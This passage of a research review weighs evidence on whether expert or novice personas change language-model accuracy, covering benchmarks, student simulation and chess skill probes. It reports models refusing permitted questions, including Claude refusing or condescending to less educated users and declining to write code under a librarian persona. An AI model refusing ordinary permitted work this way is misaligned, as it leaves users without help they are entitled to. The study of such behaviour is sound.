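Expert personas usually bring little or no improvement in the correctness of answers compared with prompts that have no persona. Four large studies published between 2023 and 2026 found this, though their results differ on how often expert personas do harm. Other studies found clear gains, perhaps because of differences in what they measured, what they compared and which models they used.

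### Graduate-level questions asked 25 times

Basil, Shapiro and colleagues (2025), in *Playing Pretend*, tested personas on six models from OpenAI and Google. They used the 198 science questions in GPQA Diamond, on which people with PhDs in the relevant field score 65%, and 300 MMLU-Pro questions on engineering, law and chemistry. They chose these three fields partly because models scored lower on them, which left room for a persona to help. Each model answered every question 25 times under each prompt.

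The expert prompts told the model it was a "world-class expert" in a subject such as physics, law or history. The three low-knowledge personas were a layperson without training, a young child who sometimes mixes things up, and a four-year-old who thinks the moon is made of cheese.

On GPQA Diamond, no expert persona significantly raised any model's accuracy, even when the expertise matched the question. Physics experts did not significantly beat the baseline on physics questions, and neither did experts in a related subject such as mathematics or an unrelated one such as economics. The only significant gain came from the young child persona, which raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy by 9.8 percentage points (interval 2.9 to 16.4). All three low-knowledge personas lowered o4-mini's accuracy, and the toddler persona also lowered GPT-4o's.

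On MMLU-Pro, five of the six models showed no significant gain from any expert persona, and Basil and colleagues counted nine significant losses. The exception was Gemini 2.0 Flash, which scored higher with each of the five expert personas tested. The engineering expert raised its accuracy by 8.9 points, with an interval from 3.3 to 14.8, while the toddler and layperson personas lowered it. Gemini 2.5 Flash showed no such gains, so Basil and colleagues suspect they are a quirk of Gemini 2.0 Flash. Knowledge at Wharton, the Wharton School's business journal, reports that the toddler persona reduced accuracy in four of the six models.

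The two intervals extend about six or seven points on either side of the estimate. If the other comparisons were about as uncertain, the study would usually have missed a true gain of three points. Asking each question 25 times reduces the randomness in a model's answers, but not the uncertainty that comes from using a limited number of questions. The study is therefore good evidence against a large, general benefit from expert personas but weak evidence against a small one.

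Some of the harm from mismatched expert personas came from refusals, which don't show how well the model would have answered. When told to act as an expert in the wrong field, Gemini 2.5 Flash refused to answer in an average of 10.6 of the 25 attempts per question, usually on the grounds that it lacked the expertise.

### Lawyers, ecologists and mothers

Zheng, Pei and colleagues (2023) tested far more roles in an earlier paper, *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful*. They used 112 occupations, such as lawyer and ecologist, and 50 other roles, mostly relationships such as mother and boss. They tested nine open, post-trained models on 2,410 multiple-choice questions from 26 MMLU subjects. Some prompts gave the role to the model ("You are a lawyer"), while others gave it to the person the model was talking to. The control prompt contained only the question.

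When Zheng and colleagues combined results across models, none of the 162 roles did significantly better than the control. Most had no significant effect, and some lowered accuracy. More roles lowered accuracy on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 than on its smaller version. No role significantly affected the two Qwen2.5 models in the main test, which had 7 and 72 billion parameters.

Roles from the question's field did better than other roles by only 0.4 percentage points, or about ten questions out of 2,410. Prompts that gave the role to the listener also did slightly better than those that gave it to the model.

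These roles are a weak test of implied competence, because "You are a lawyer" does not imply that the lawyer is good. Basil and colleagues' "world-class" experts come closer to testing skill. But if naming the right profession helped models recall what they know about a subject, as Salewski and colleagues' experiments suggested, Zheng and colleagues should have found a larger difference between roles from the right field and other roles.

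### Experts written for each question

A more specific expert persona might work better. Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Principled Personas* on nine post-trained open models and 27 tasks totalling 21,575 questions. Some prompts used the same expert for every question in a task, such as an expert in biology. For others, a language model wrote three expert personas for each question, each narrower than the last. For a question about waking a sleepwalker, the three were experts in human health, sleep disorders and somnambulism.

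Luz de Araujo and colleagues counted an expert persona as successful on a task if it raised accuracy or made no significant difference. This standard is lenient because a persona with no effect would always succeed. Success rates ranged from 78% to 100% of tasks, depending on the model and the kind of expert. In the best case, moderately specific experts significantly raised Llama-3.1-70B's accuracy on 37% of tasks and lowered it on none. In the worst case, the narrowest experts lowered Gemma-2-27B's accuracy on 22% of tasks, twice as many as they improved.

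Averaged over models and tasks, the two narrower kinds of expert persona gave significant gains, while the broad and fixed experts did not. The effects were small. Each step toward a narrower specialty added 0.8 percentage points, each step up in education added 0.7, and each step closer to the subject of the question added 0.2.

Part of the gain from narrow expert personas may have come from hints about the task. In one task, a model has to answer from a passage that deliberately contradicts real-world facts. A sample persona for it described an expert in applying information from a passage "even if it contradicts your prior knowledge". That instruction would help without any mention of an expert. Expert personas helped or did no harm on this task in every model. In physics and engineering, where an expert's title contains less information about the answer, they did harm or failed to help.

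### Lower accuracy and some higher ratings

*Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (Hu, Rostami and Thomason, 2026) compared the effects of personas on accuracy and on judged quality in the same models. It measured accuracy with MMLU and quality with MT-Bench, which has 80 open-ended questions, each with a follow-up, in eight categories. Another language model, Qwen3-32B, rated the MT-Bench answers from 1 to 10. The paper also introduces PRISM, a training method that teaches a model to answer as it would with an expert persona, but only where the persona helps.

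MMLU accuracy fell from 71.6% without a persona to 68.0% with a very short expert persona and 66.3% with a long one. MT-Bench ratings rose in five of eight categories (writing, roleplay, reasoning, extracting information, and science and technology) and fell in mathematics, coding and the humanities. Hu and colleagues argue that models learn to follow directions about format and tone during post-training, and that a persona strengthens those habits. They argue that factual recall comes from pretraining, and that extra directions interfere with it.

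The ratings are weaker evidence for this than the number of improved categories suggests. For Qwen2.5-7B, the gains range from 0.1 points for writing and roleplay to 0.6 for science, while coding and the humanities fell by more than 0.6. The average barely changed, from 7.56 to 7.53. Each category has only ten questions, and the reported margins are about 0.2 to 1.0 points, so the smallest gains are indistinguishable from noise. Results also varied by model, with ratings rising in four categories for Llama-3.1-8B and falling in all eight for Mistral-7B.

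The losses on MMLU were more consistent. The table gives accuracy for five models under four prompts. The two R1 models learned to reason from the output of DeepSeek-R1, a larger reasoning model. The last column is the average over all 12 personas in the study, including a safety monitor and a critic.

| Model | Default system prompt | Empty system prompt | Matching expert | Average persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
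| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.7% | 71.3% | 69.0% | 66.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 59.8% | not tested | 58.4% | 58.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68.4% | 64.0% | 46.3% | 49.1% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 53.1% | 51.0% | 50.5% | 49.5% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 52.6% | 51.5% | 34.4% | 35.1% |

Personas of all kinds hurt performance, and the matching expert persona was not consistently better or worse than the average one. The claim to expertise therefore probably did not cause the harm.

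Llama's loss of 22 points also doesn't look like lost knowledge. Its accuracy in the social sciences fell from 77.3% to 21.8%, which is below the roughly 25% expected from guessing. Hu and colleagues scored MMLU by comparing the probabilities a model gave to the four answer letters, so the persona may have made Llama favour certain letters regardless of the question. The persona they used for social sciences and miscellaneous subjects also described a helpful assistant rather than an expert.

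### Correct answers and impressive answers

One explanation for the conflicting results is that expert personas make answers look better without making them correct more often. A science expert persona raised Qwen2.5-7B's rating on open science questions by 0.6 points but did not improve its accuracy on MMLU's science questions.

Hu and colleagues also found that a model judge can prefer worse answers. When Mistral-7B rated its own answers one at a time, it scored the version written with a mathematician persona higher in 68 of 100 comparisons. Yet on MT-Bench, with Qwen3-32B as the judge, the same persona lowered Mistral's mathematics rating from 9.05 to 6.10. The two figures come from different questions, but Hu and colleagues conclude that Mistral was rewarding long, step-by-step answers even when they were wrong. In one case, Mistral had to find the probability of rolling a total of at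 least 3 with two dice. Without a persona, it correctly subtracted the one outcome below 3 and got 35/36. With the mathematician persona, it wrongly added 3 and 6 to get nine outcomes.

The choice of questions can also reverse the result. Xiao and colleagues found that expert roles selected to suit each question raised scores slightly on advice, from 4.38 to 4.40 out of 5, but lowered them on explanations, from 4.44 to 4.32. Roles helped in medicine and psychology, while answers without a role received the highest ratings in finance, law, science and technology.

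These differences are small, but so are many of the differences researchers report in favour of personas. A test consisting mostly of medical advice would favour expert roles, while one consisting of science explanations would not. A one-line expert role did not change the accuracy rating, although the detailed ones did.

In programming, too, personas affect correctness differently from other kinds of quality. *The Impact of Prompt Programming on Function-Level Code Generation* (2024) reports that personas lowered the share of programs that passed their tests but made the code easier to maintain. Salomon, Israel and colleagues (2026), in *The Librarian Who Refused to Code*, compared two engineer personas on Claude Opus. The minimalist persona reduced the visible output by 30% and the thorough one increased it, but neither made the programs more correct.

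The choice of measure therefore explains some of the conflict, including much of the gap between the large improvement in judged quality that Xu and colleagues reported and the 1% gain in accuracy that Vaugrante and colleagues found with the same technique. It can't explain all of it, because Kong and colleagues' role-play prompts produced large gains on questions with a single correct answer.

### The prompt used for comparison

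Results also depend on what researchers compare a persona with. Luz de Araujo and colleagues reviewed 21 earlier papers that used personas to improve performance and found that some, including the one by Salewski and colleagues, did not test a prompt without a persona.

Many chat models come with a default system prompt, a standing instruction that precedes the user's message, and a persona often replaces it. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, leaving the system prompt empty lowered MMLU scores by 4.4 points for Llama-3.1-8B but only 0.4 points for Qwen2.5-7B. Part of Llama's loss with a persona may therefore have come from removing the default prompt.

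A weak baseline can also make almost any persona look useful. In *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get* (2026), the open model GPT-OSS-120B solved 36.7% of 1,055 programming problems with a neutral prompt. All 18 demographic personas raised this figure, by 3.4 to 5.7 points. If the researchers had tested only an expert programmer persona and found a similar gain, they could easily have credited it to expertise.

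Basil and colleagues' baseline may have had the opposite problem and hidden a benefit of expert personas. Its system prompt already described the model as "a very intelligent assistant", so they measured what a claim of expertise adds to a claim of intelligence. They didn't test the models without that phrase, so this is a conjecture, but the evidence from Llama and GPT-OSS-120B shows that a baseline can shift the result by several points.

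### Length, detail and placement

Hu and colleagues wrote each persona at three lengths, about 5, 75 and 150 tokens. Long personas lowered MMLU accuracy more than very short ones did, but generally produced larger gains in the MT-Bench categories that improved. A long description of a safety monitor raised the share of harmful requests that a model refused on one test by 17.7 points, while a short one raised it by 8.9.

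This is direct evidence that length matters, but the longer personas also contain more instructions. The shortest mathematician persona is "You are a mathematician." The longest adds instructions to double-check every operation and look out for sign errors. A prompt could include those instructions without mentioning a mathematician, but Hu and colleagues did not test them separately.

The length of a persona doesn't by itself predict whether it helps. Luz de Araujo and colleagues got their best results from single sentences that named a narrow specialism. The R1 models, however, seemed to benefit from almost any extra text, and their reasoning ratings rose whichever persona they had. R1-Distill-Llama-8B scored 5.35 without a persona, 6.24 with an average persona and 6.35 with the matching expert. Hu and colleagues think the longer context encouraged the reasoning that these models had learned.

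Moving the persona between the system prompt and the user's message made a difference for Llama but very little for Qwen or the larger Mixtral. Placement could therefore explain why two studies of the same model disagree, but there is little evidence that it explains the wider conflict.

### Picking the best of many personas

In Khan and colleagues' study, picking the best of several prompts made the expert roles look better than they were, and this problem grows with the number of personas. When Zheng and colleagues used the correct answers to pick the best of 162 roles for each question, accuracy rose substantially. But they could not reliably predict which role to use. They tried choosing the role most similar to the question and training classifiers to pick one, but most methods barely beat a random choice, and for Qwen they did worse than random.

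Chance alone could produce this pattern. Suppose a model guesses at random on a question with four options, and guesses again under each new role. With ten roles, the chance that at least one guess is correct is 1 − 0.75¹⁰, or 94%. In practice the answers under different roles are not independent, but 162 roles still leave plenty of room for a lucky guess. Basil and colleagues also found that personas greatly changed the results on individual questions, in both directions, but had little overall effect.

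Selecting the worst result exaggerates harm in the same way. Luz de Araujo and colleagues tested whether irrelevant details affected performance by giving models one of 12 names or one of six favourite colours, then comparing the worst name or colour with the baseline. They found a significant effect in 14% to 59% of tasks, depending on the model and the detail. Some of these effects probably come from picking the worst case, but the largest drop was almost 30 points, which is too large to be chance on tests of this size. Their software extracted answers by matching patterns in the text, so a change in how a model formatted its answer may have contributed.

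A favourite colour in the prompt can change a score more than an expert title usually does. A gain of a few points from one expert persona on one benchmark is therefore weak evidence that implied expertise helped. Findings of harm need the same caution. *Persona is a Double-edged Sword* (Kim, Yang and Jung, 2024) found that role-play prompts lowered Llama 3's performance on 7 of 12 reasoning datasets, which is about what chance would give. This explanation has strong direct support, particularly for studies that report only the best of many prompts.

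### Base models and post-trained models

Expert personas began as a technique for base models, but all the studies in this section used post-trained models, which also treat a persona as an instruction. Post-training could therefore explain why early results were more favourable.

No published study appears to have tested this by giving a base model and its post-trained version the same persona prompts. The row labelled "Base Model" in Hu and colleagues' results refers to a post-trained model with its default system prompt, not a base model.

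The closest evidence comes from differences between post-trained models. Hu and colleagues ranked their models by how heavily they thought developers had trained each one to follow system prompts. The more heavily trained models lost more accuracy on MMLU when given a persona, and generally refused more harmful requests when given the safety persona. The matching expert persona lowered MMLU accuracy by 1.4 points for Mistral, 2.7 for Qwen and 22.1 for Llama. This fits the idea that post-training makes models more responsive to personas, but the three models come from different companies and differ in many other ways, so the effect of post-training on expert personas is still a conjecture.

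A direct test would be fairly easy, since developers have released both base and assistant versions of several open models. "You are a physicist" is a natural way to begin a conversation with an assistant, but few books or web pages begin that way, so a base model might respond weakly just because the sentence is unusual. Naming the author of a page of worked answers would suit both versions better. Researchers should also compare the probabilities of both whole answers and answer letters, in case the persona affects only the format.

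### A default that is already competent

Post-training might also reduce the benefit of expert personas by making models answer like competent authors without being asked. Developers reward correct and helpful answers, so the author a model imitates by default may already be close to the best it can imitate. An expert persona would then add little, though a low-knowledge persona could still make the answers much worse.

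The two kinds of programmer from the start of the report, with bug rates of 60% and 10%, show how this would work. Suppose an expert label appears ten times as often on a strong programmer's code as on a weak one's, and a novice label appears ten times as often on a weak programmer's code as on a strong one's. The table shows the predicted bug rate when weak programmers are half of all authors, as in the original example, and when post-training has reduced their share to 5%.

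| Share of weak authors by default | No label | Expert label | Novice label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 35% | 15% | 55% |
| 5% | 13% | 10% | 27% |

With an even mix, the expert label lowers the bug rate by about 20 percentage points and the novice label raises it by about the same amount. With a competent default, the expert label lowers it by only 2 points, while the novice label raises it by 15. Basil and colleagues similarly found that expert personas rarely helped, while low-knowledge personas often hurt.

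There is some indirect evidence that post-training has this effect. Evans and colleagues found that base models did worse on questions about common misconceptions than chat models of similar ability. Lennart Meincke, who worked on the Wharton study, told Knowledge at Wharton that when language models first appeared, people expected personas to help, "but it matters less today". This is his informed opinion, but the study tested only models from 2024 and 2025 and did not measure change over time.

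Newer models may also have less need for a role that gets them to write out their reasoning, as role-play did with ChatGPT. When Vaugrante and colleagues asked six models from 2024 and earlier to think step by step, average accuracy did not change. They note that the latest models seemed to do this by default. But GPT-3.5 often didn't, and it showed no significant gain either, so this can only be part of the explanation.

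Other results fit the idea of a competent default less well. Luz de Araujo and colleagues found that larger models gained more from expert personas written for each question, and that size made no significant difference to the gain from fixed ones. Larger models should have gained less if models needed experts less as they improved. Gemini 2.0 Flash gained almost nine points from the engineering expert, so its default on those questions was evidently not the best it could do.

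Obedience to instructions could also produce the imbalance between expert and novice personas. A model that is already doing its best can't follow an instruction to do better, but it can follow one to act less capable. Salomon and colleagues found a case of this in July 2026, when they asked Claude Opus and GPT-5.5 to write programs in the role of a research librarian. Claude's average correctness fell from 0.92 to 0.67. It included a disclaimer in the voice of a librarian in 55 of 60 answers, and wrote no code in 12. If those 12 answers scored zero and would otherwise have averaged 0.92, they account for about three-quarters of the drop. GPT-5.5 wrote no such disclaimers and included code in all 59 of its complete answers.

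## Asking a model to write as a novice

In a low-knowledge persona prompt, the model is told that it is a novice, layperson or child. If the model responds by predicting what such a person would write, its answers should get worse and its errors should resemble those of real novices, who share misconceptions, find some questions harder than others and still get many things right. A model that is only following an instruction to do badly could reach the same score with mistakes that no novice would make. We therefore need to know whether the errors resemble those of real novices, as well as whether the persona lowers performance.

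### Children and other people's beliefs

In *Large language models are able to downplay their cognitive abilities*, Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 play children aged one to six in 1,296 conversations with a parent. Each conversation led up to a standard test of whether a child understands that someone else can have a false belief. In one test, a boy, Maxi, puts chocolate in a cupboard and leaves, and his mother moves it to a drawer. The parent then asks where Maxi will look. Three-year-olds often say the drawer, because they know the chocolate is there, but from about age four most children say the cupboard. In the other, a candy box turns out to contain pencils, and the child has to say what a sister who hasn't looked inside will think it contains.

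Both models generally gave more correct answers as the simulated child's age rose. GPT-4 followed real children's development more closely overall, but in the chocolate test it answered correctly too often even when simulating a one-year-old. Milička and colleagues calculated accuracy only from answers that named one of the two expected places or contents, so babble did not lower a persona's score. One simulated one-year-old named the right place in toddler-like speech, answering "Cup-cup! Choco!"

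Some prompts stated the child's age, while others contained about 100 lines of real conversation with a child. Milička and colleagues judged the real conversations the most effective kind of prompt, although GPT-4 was still noticeably too accurate with them. Because these prompts never mentioned age, this is fairly good evidence that a model can infer ability from the way someone talks. But the tests are famous, and the models' training data probably included the ages at which children pass them. The models may have inferred an age from the conversation and then reproduced the textbook result for it.

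In a third kind of prompt, the model first explained, as an expert, how this ability develops. One simulated two-year-old then answered "Cupboard!", with a note saying that a child of two would not understand that Maxi's belief was out of date. The answer was apparently meant to be the typical mistake, but it was correct. So a score that is too high doesn't always mean the model ignored the persona.

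### Real pupils and simulated pupils

Schools and test publishers want to test questions on simulated students, so researchers have compared the answers of low-knowledge personas with real students' exam results. Early findings were encouraging. In *Using LLMs to simulate students' responses to exam questions*, Benedetto, Aradelli and colleagues (2024) wrote a prompt that had GPT-3.5 answer science and English reading exams at several skill levels, and reported that it worked across subjects. The review *Simulating Students with Large Language Models* (2025) concludes from their study that success depends on a well-crafted prompt.

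A larger comparison with real pupils gave a much worse match. In *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough*, Balog and Bakken (2026) used reading tests taken by 2,359 Norwegian pupils in grades 4 to 6. They asked six models to answer as "a typical 10-11 year old student would", adding that the student might not always be right. The last column of the table shows how far the spread of each set of individual scores was from that of the first group of pupils, where 0 means an identical spread.

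| Who answered | Correct answers | Distance from pupils' scores |
|---|---|---|
| Pupils, first group | 68.7% | 0 |
| Pupils, second group | 66.1% | 0.006 |
| Random guessing | 37.8% | 0.518 |
| Mixtral-8x22B as a fifth-grader | 95.6% | 0.634 |
| GPT-4o-mini as a fifth-grader | 95.8% | 0.646 |
| Llama-3.3-70B as a fifth-grader | 96.6% | 0.679 |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite as a fifth-grader | 97.2% | 0.713 |
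| GPT-5.4 as a fifth-grader | 97.4% | 0.732 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash as a fifth-grader | 98.5% | 0.773 |

These models scored between 95.6% and 98.5% with the persona, so it can't have lowered their accuracy by much. For both OpenAI and Google, the more capable model resembled the pupils less than the weaker one did.

The wording of the prompt may explain part of the mismatch. If 69% of pupils answer a question correctly, the typical answer is the right one, so a model that gives the typical answer to every question could score far above a typical pupil. But it still seems unlikely that the models realistically estimated how often pupils fail. Balog and Bakken drew answers at a temperature of 0.7, which favours the more probable answer. At that setting, a model that gave the right answer to a true-or-false question a probability of 69% would choose it about 76% of the time, not 96%.

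Balog and Bakken got closer to the real scores by having the model extract a limited number of statements from the text, then answer from those statements alone. The model can then fail because it lacks information, without having to imitate a child's reasoning.

*Can LLMs Reliably Simulate Real Students' Abilities in Mathematics and Reading Comprehension?* (2025) tested whether personas could make models perform at a particular grade level. Education Week (2025) reports that none of the models tested matched real students in the United States in the 4th, 8th or 12th grade. When the prompt didn't specify a grade, models scored as much as 33 to 40 percentile points above the average student in reading.

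A weak model can also score like weak students without imitating them. *Take Out Your Calculators* (2026), which simulated students at four levels of a US national assessment, notes that the result depends on whether the model can solve the question itself. A realistic average score is therefore weak evidence of imitation unless the same model scores higher without the persona.

### Mistakes that people actually make

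Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models*, describe a problem they call the competence paradox. Developers train a model to be broadly capable and to correct itself, but users then ask it to behave as if it knew only part of a subject. Yuan and colleagues argue that a model can't "unknow" a method it has learned, so expert knowledge keeps shaping its answers even when it plays a beginner.

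For a simulation to be faithful, they require the model to apply a misconception consistently wherever it is relevant, give explanations that follow from what the student knows, and otherwise perform at the student's level. For example, a model simulating a pupil who thinks that decimals with more digits are larger should rank 0.45 above 0.5 and 0.125 above 0.3, but should still be able to add whole numbers. An instruction to act like a fifth-grader does not specify which misconceptions the student has or what else the student knows and can do.

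The argument is conceptual, and retained knowledge can't be the whole obstacle to imitating a novice. *Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) examines Maia-2, a chess model trained to predict the moves of players at a given rating. The researchers could still detect chess concepts inside the network when it blundered like a weak player. A model can therefore imitate weak performance without losing its knowledge, at least if its training rewards accurate imitation of less skilled people.

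*Imperfectly Imperfect* (Weatherhead, Belbasis and colleagues, 2026) tests for specific errors with trick questions that tempt people toward one particular wrong answer. One question asks how much dirt is in a hole three feet deep, wide and long. Many people multiply and say 27 cubic feet, but a hole contains no dirt. Each simulated person had a stated level of cognitive reflection, the tendency to check intuitive answers. This avoids the problem with asking for a typical pupil, because someone at the lowest level should usually fall for the trick.

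The table shows how often people and personas gave the tempting wrong answer, calculated from the differences that Weatherhead and colleagues report. The first test is established, and its figure for people is an estimate for participants who had not seen the questions before. The second test was new, so no human answers to it were public when developers trained the models.

| Who answered | Tempting answer, established test | Tempting answer, new test |
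|---|---|---|
| People | 33.3% | 41.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 33.2% | 25.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 18.3% | 15.8% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 10.3% | 13.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 got every question right in all four runs, whatever level the prompt assigned. The other three models made the human mistake, but Weatherhead and colleagues had selected them because they made it in earlier trials, so they may not be typical of current models.

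The average also makes Claude Sonnet 5 look closer to people on the established test than it is. On the new test, 69% of people scored between one and three out of four, compared with 7% to 35% of the personas played by Sonnet 5, Gemini and DeepSeek. About half or more of each model's personas saw through every trick and had perfect scores, while most of the others got no more than one question right. These models therefore exaggerated the differences between people. *The Chameleon's Limit* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar exaggeration in personality. The models that followed their assigned traits most closely produced differences between personas several times larger than those normally found between people.

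The same simulated people gave realistic answers to questionnaires about their personality and how much they enjoy thinking. Weatherhead and colleagues' results therefore show that a model can describe itself as the assigned person without reasoning like that person.

Other evidence on novice errors is mixed. In *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models*, experts who did not know which errors were real found the generated Java errors functionally indistinguishable from students' own. The match was worse on problems that students struggled with more. In mathematics, *MCQ Difficulty Prediction via Modeling Learner Heterogeneity Using Data-Driven Cognitive Profiling* (2026) describes earlier work in which models wrote plausible wrong options for multiple-choice questions but missed students' actual misconceptions.

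A model writing as a novice also needs to estimate which questions people find hard, so that it fails on those. The Decoder's *The curse of knowledge means smarter AI models aren't better* describes a study by Li and colleagues that compared models' difficulty rankings with human difficulty. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none, GPT-5 scored 0.34 and the older GPT-4.1 scored 0.44. Some researchers have therefore trained models to imitate learners instead of relying on prompts. *StudentSim* (2026), for example, trains each simulator on a real learner's records and tests it on other records from the same learner.

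### When the reader is the novice

The personas above describe the author of an answer, but a prompt can also describe the reader. A skilled author writing for a beginner should use simpler words and still get the same facts right. So if accuracy falls when only the reader seems less educated, the author's implied competence is not the obvious explanation.

Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, tested this by putting a short self-description of the user before multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA and SciQ, a set of school science questions. One user was a neuroscientist with a Harvard doctorate. Another came from a small Russian village, had little schooling and wrote broken English. GPT-4, Claude Opus and Llama 3-8B all did significantly worse on TruthfulQA for the less educated users than with no description.

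Those users differed in dialect and hobbies as well as education. A second test used pairs of descriptions with similar language and identical interests, so that the members of each pair differed only in education:

| Model and test | No description | US, more educated | US, less educated | Iran, more educated | Iran, less educated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, TruthfulQA | 81.0% | 79.9% | 79.1% | 80.4% | 80.2% |
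| GPT-4, SciQ | 96.2% | 95.4% | 96.2% | 96.0% | 95.4% |
| Claude Opus, TruthfulQA | 78.2% | 76.5% | 74.1% | 77.4% | 66.2% |
| Claude Opus, SciQ | 95.6% | 94.1% | 91.7% | 94.8% | 69.3% |
| Llama 3-8B, TruthfulQA | 44.1% | 48.5% | 45.7% | 48.4% | 50.1% |
| Llama 3-8B, SciQ | 88.7% | 67.4% | 74.3% | 77.0% | 66.0% |

With these matched descriptions, GPT-4 showed no significant effect, so its earlier losses may have come from the dialect or other details. Llama lost accuracy on SciQ with every description, even those of educated users, so education was not the main cause there either. Only Claude did consistently worse for less educated users, and its largest loss by far was for the one from Iran.

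Some of Claude's lost accuracy came from refusals, which counted as incorrect. Averaged over both tests, it refused 3.6% of questions when the prompt didn't describe the user and 10.9% when it described a less educated foreign user. The results cover three models from 2023 and 2024. There seems to be no direct replication on newer models, so the effect may be smaller or absent today.

### Adaptation, bias or authorship

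Claude may have been adapting its answers to the reader. In some refusals it told users that a question seemed outside their experience, or suggested talking about fishing or old cars instead. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that post-training could encourage this. Human raters who know little about a subject may prefer answers that confirm what they already believe, and training on their ratings teaches the model to give such answers. This should lower accuracy most on TruthfulQA, where the wrong options are popular misconceptions. But Claude's accuracy for the less educated Iranian user fell by 26 points on SciQ and only 12 on TruthfulQA.

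Learned bias fits some results better. Another test used descriptions adapted from those of real PhD students. Claude scored 76% and 72% on TruthfulQA for the two Iranian users, and 82% and 81% for the two Chinese users. It also did worse on average for women than for men. These users had similar levels of education, so an estimate of their knowledge doesn't explain the differences well. Claude was also more likely to refuse when less educated users from Iran or Russia asked about subjects such as nuclear power and weapons, which looks like suspicion of the user.

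Claude may also have treated the person described as the author of the answer. When a user with little schooling asked about the evolution of the egg, Claude replied in a rural American dialect that biology "wasn't exactly a priority subject for us country folk". The prompt's layout encouraged this, because the question came straight after a first-person description and the same person could plausibly go on to answer it. Answers written in such a voice were not always ignorant, though. In another reply, Claude wrote in broken English but correctly said that Greek and Roman statues were originally painted.

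The three explanations can each be true of different answers. Researchers could separate them by varying the author and the reader independently, with an expert answering Alexei in one prompt and Alexei answering an expert in another. If inferred authorship is the cause, accuracy should fall only when Alexei is the author. Researchers could also vary the user's English without including a stereotyped biography. *Lost in Translation* (2026) shows that this is feasible. It translated Chinese requests into English at different levels of fluency, and fluency had almost no correlation (0.06) with how closely the translation matched the original request.

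### Why it is easier to lower a score than to raise it

Novice personas often change scores more than expert personas do, partly because a high starting score has more room to fall than to rise. Claude Opus answered 95.6% of the SciQ questions correctly without a description of the user, so no prompt could have added more than 4.4 percentage points, while describing the user as a less educated Iranian lowered its score by 26 points. A fair comparison needs questions on which the model starts near the middle of the scale.

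A model can lose marks for many reasons unrelated to an estimate of skill, such as refusing, staying in character or failing on purpose. To gain marks, it has to give correct answers that it would not otherwise have given. In Salewski and colleagues' gambling game, child personas earned less, and the design ruled out refusals and writing style as explanations. But the persona was still an instruction, so the model may have played worse to stay in character.

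Low-knowledge personas do not always lower performance either. They had no effect on Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the trick questions and at most a small effect in the Norwegian reading test. In the Wharton study, one such persona raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy.

When a persona does lower a score, the model is performing below its capability under that prompt, but this doesn't show that its ordinary answers are below its capability too. In the example of the two kinds of programmer, a novice label sharply raised the predicted bug rate both when the authors were evenly mixed and when most were strong. We would therefore expect a large drop whether the default author is mediocre or already very good. Only a prompt that raises performance above the default can show that the model's ordinary answers are below its capability.

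## Player skill inside chess models

A chess game is a text by two authors whose skill is on record. Most of the models in this section learned from games on Lichess, an online chess site that gives its players Elo ratings, numbers computed from their results. The difference between two ratings predicts how a game will go:

Expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

D is the player's rating minus the opponent's, and the score is 1 for a win, ½ for a draw and 0 for a loss. A player who is 200 points ahead should score about 76%. *Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) points out that some Lichess players are 2,600 points apart, or 13 times that gap.

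Chess engines, which play far better than any person, can score individual moves. They usually measure mistakes in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. *Accelerating Skill Assessment in Chess* (2026) describes how some researchers have estimated players' strength from how far their moves fall short of the best ones, and how others have predicted ratings from the moves of a single game. A record of moves therefore contains evidence about skill, and researchers can check any estimate against the players' ratings. Chess also avoids two problems with personas, because a list of moves has no professional tone and contains no instructions.

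### A model that never saw a rating

Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, tested whether a model would learn to estimate players' skill without being given their ratings. He trained two small GPT models from scratch on 16 million Lichess games in standard notation (e.g. "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3"). One had 8 layers and 25 million parameters, and the other had 16 layers and 50 million. Both read the games one character at a time and learned only to predict the next character. They were not given the rules of chess or the positions of the pieces.

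The larger model made legal moves 99.8% of the time. It scored 64% against the chess engine Stockfish at its weakest setting, rated about 1300. All 100 games in a random sample had departed from the training data by the tenth turn, so the model wasn't just copying old games.

Karvonen then trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a property off a model's internal activations, to estimate White's rating between turns 25 and 35. Its estimates were off by 150 points on average, but most games in the data had ratings between 1550 and 1900, so even a poor method would seldom be far off. The same kind of probe was off by 215 points on an untrained network with random weights.

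He therefore had the probe do an easier and more clear-cut task, classifying White's rating as below 1550 or above 2050. Its accuracy was 90.5% on the 16-layer model and 88.6% on the 8-layer one, compared with 69.3% and 70.2% on untrained networks of the same sizes. An untrained network's activations still contain some information about the input text that a probe can use. The other 18 to 21 percentage points came from training the models to predict moves.

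The result doesn't show whether the models estimated each player's skill separately or kept one estimate for the whole game. Games between players of similar strength are much more common on Lichess than uneven ones, so a probe for White's rating would work about as well either way.

Probes for skill were most accurate at the last layer, while probes for the positions of the pieces peaked earlier, at layer 6 in the 8-layer model and layer 12 in the 16-layer model. Karvonen hypothesizes that the models compute the position and the plausible moves in parallel with the players' skill, and that the skill estimate affects the choice of move only near the end of the network.

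### Adding and subtracting skill

A probe can find information that a model never uses. To test whether the skill estimate affects play, Karvonen changed it directly, a technique called steering. He recorded the average activations in 2,000 games by strong players and 2,000 games by weak ones, again between turns 25 and 35, and subtracted the second average from the first. This gave him a skill vector, v, which he added to the model's internal state, x, in several layers and at every character:

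x′ = x + αv

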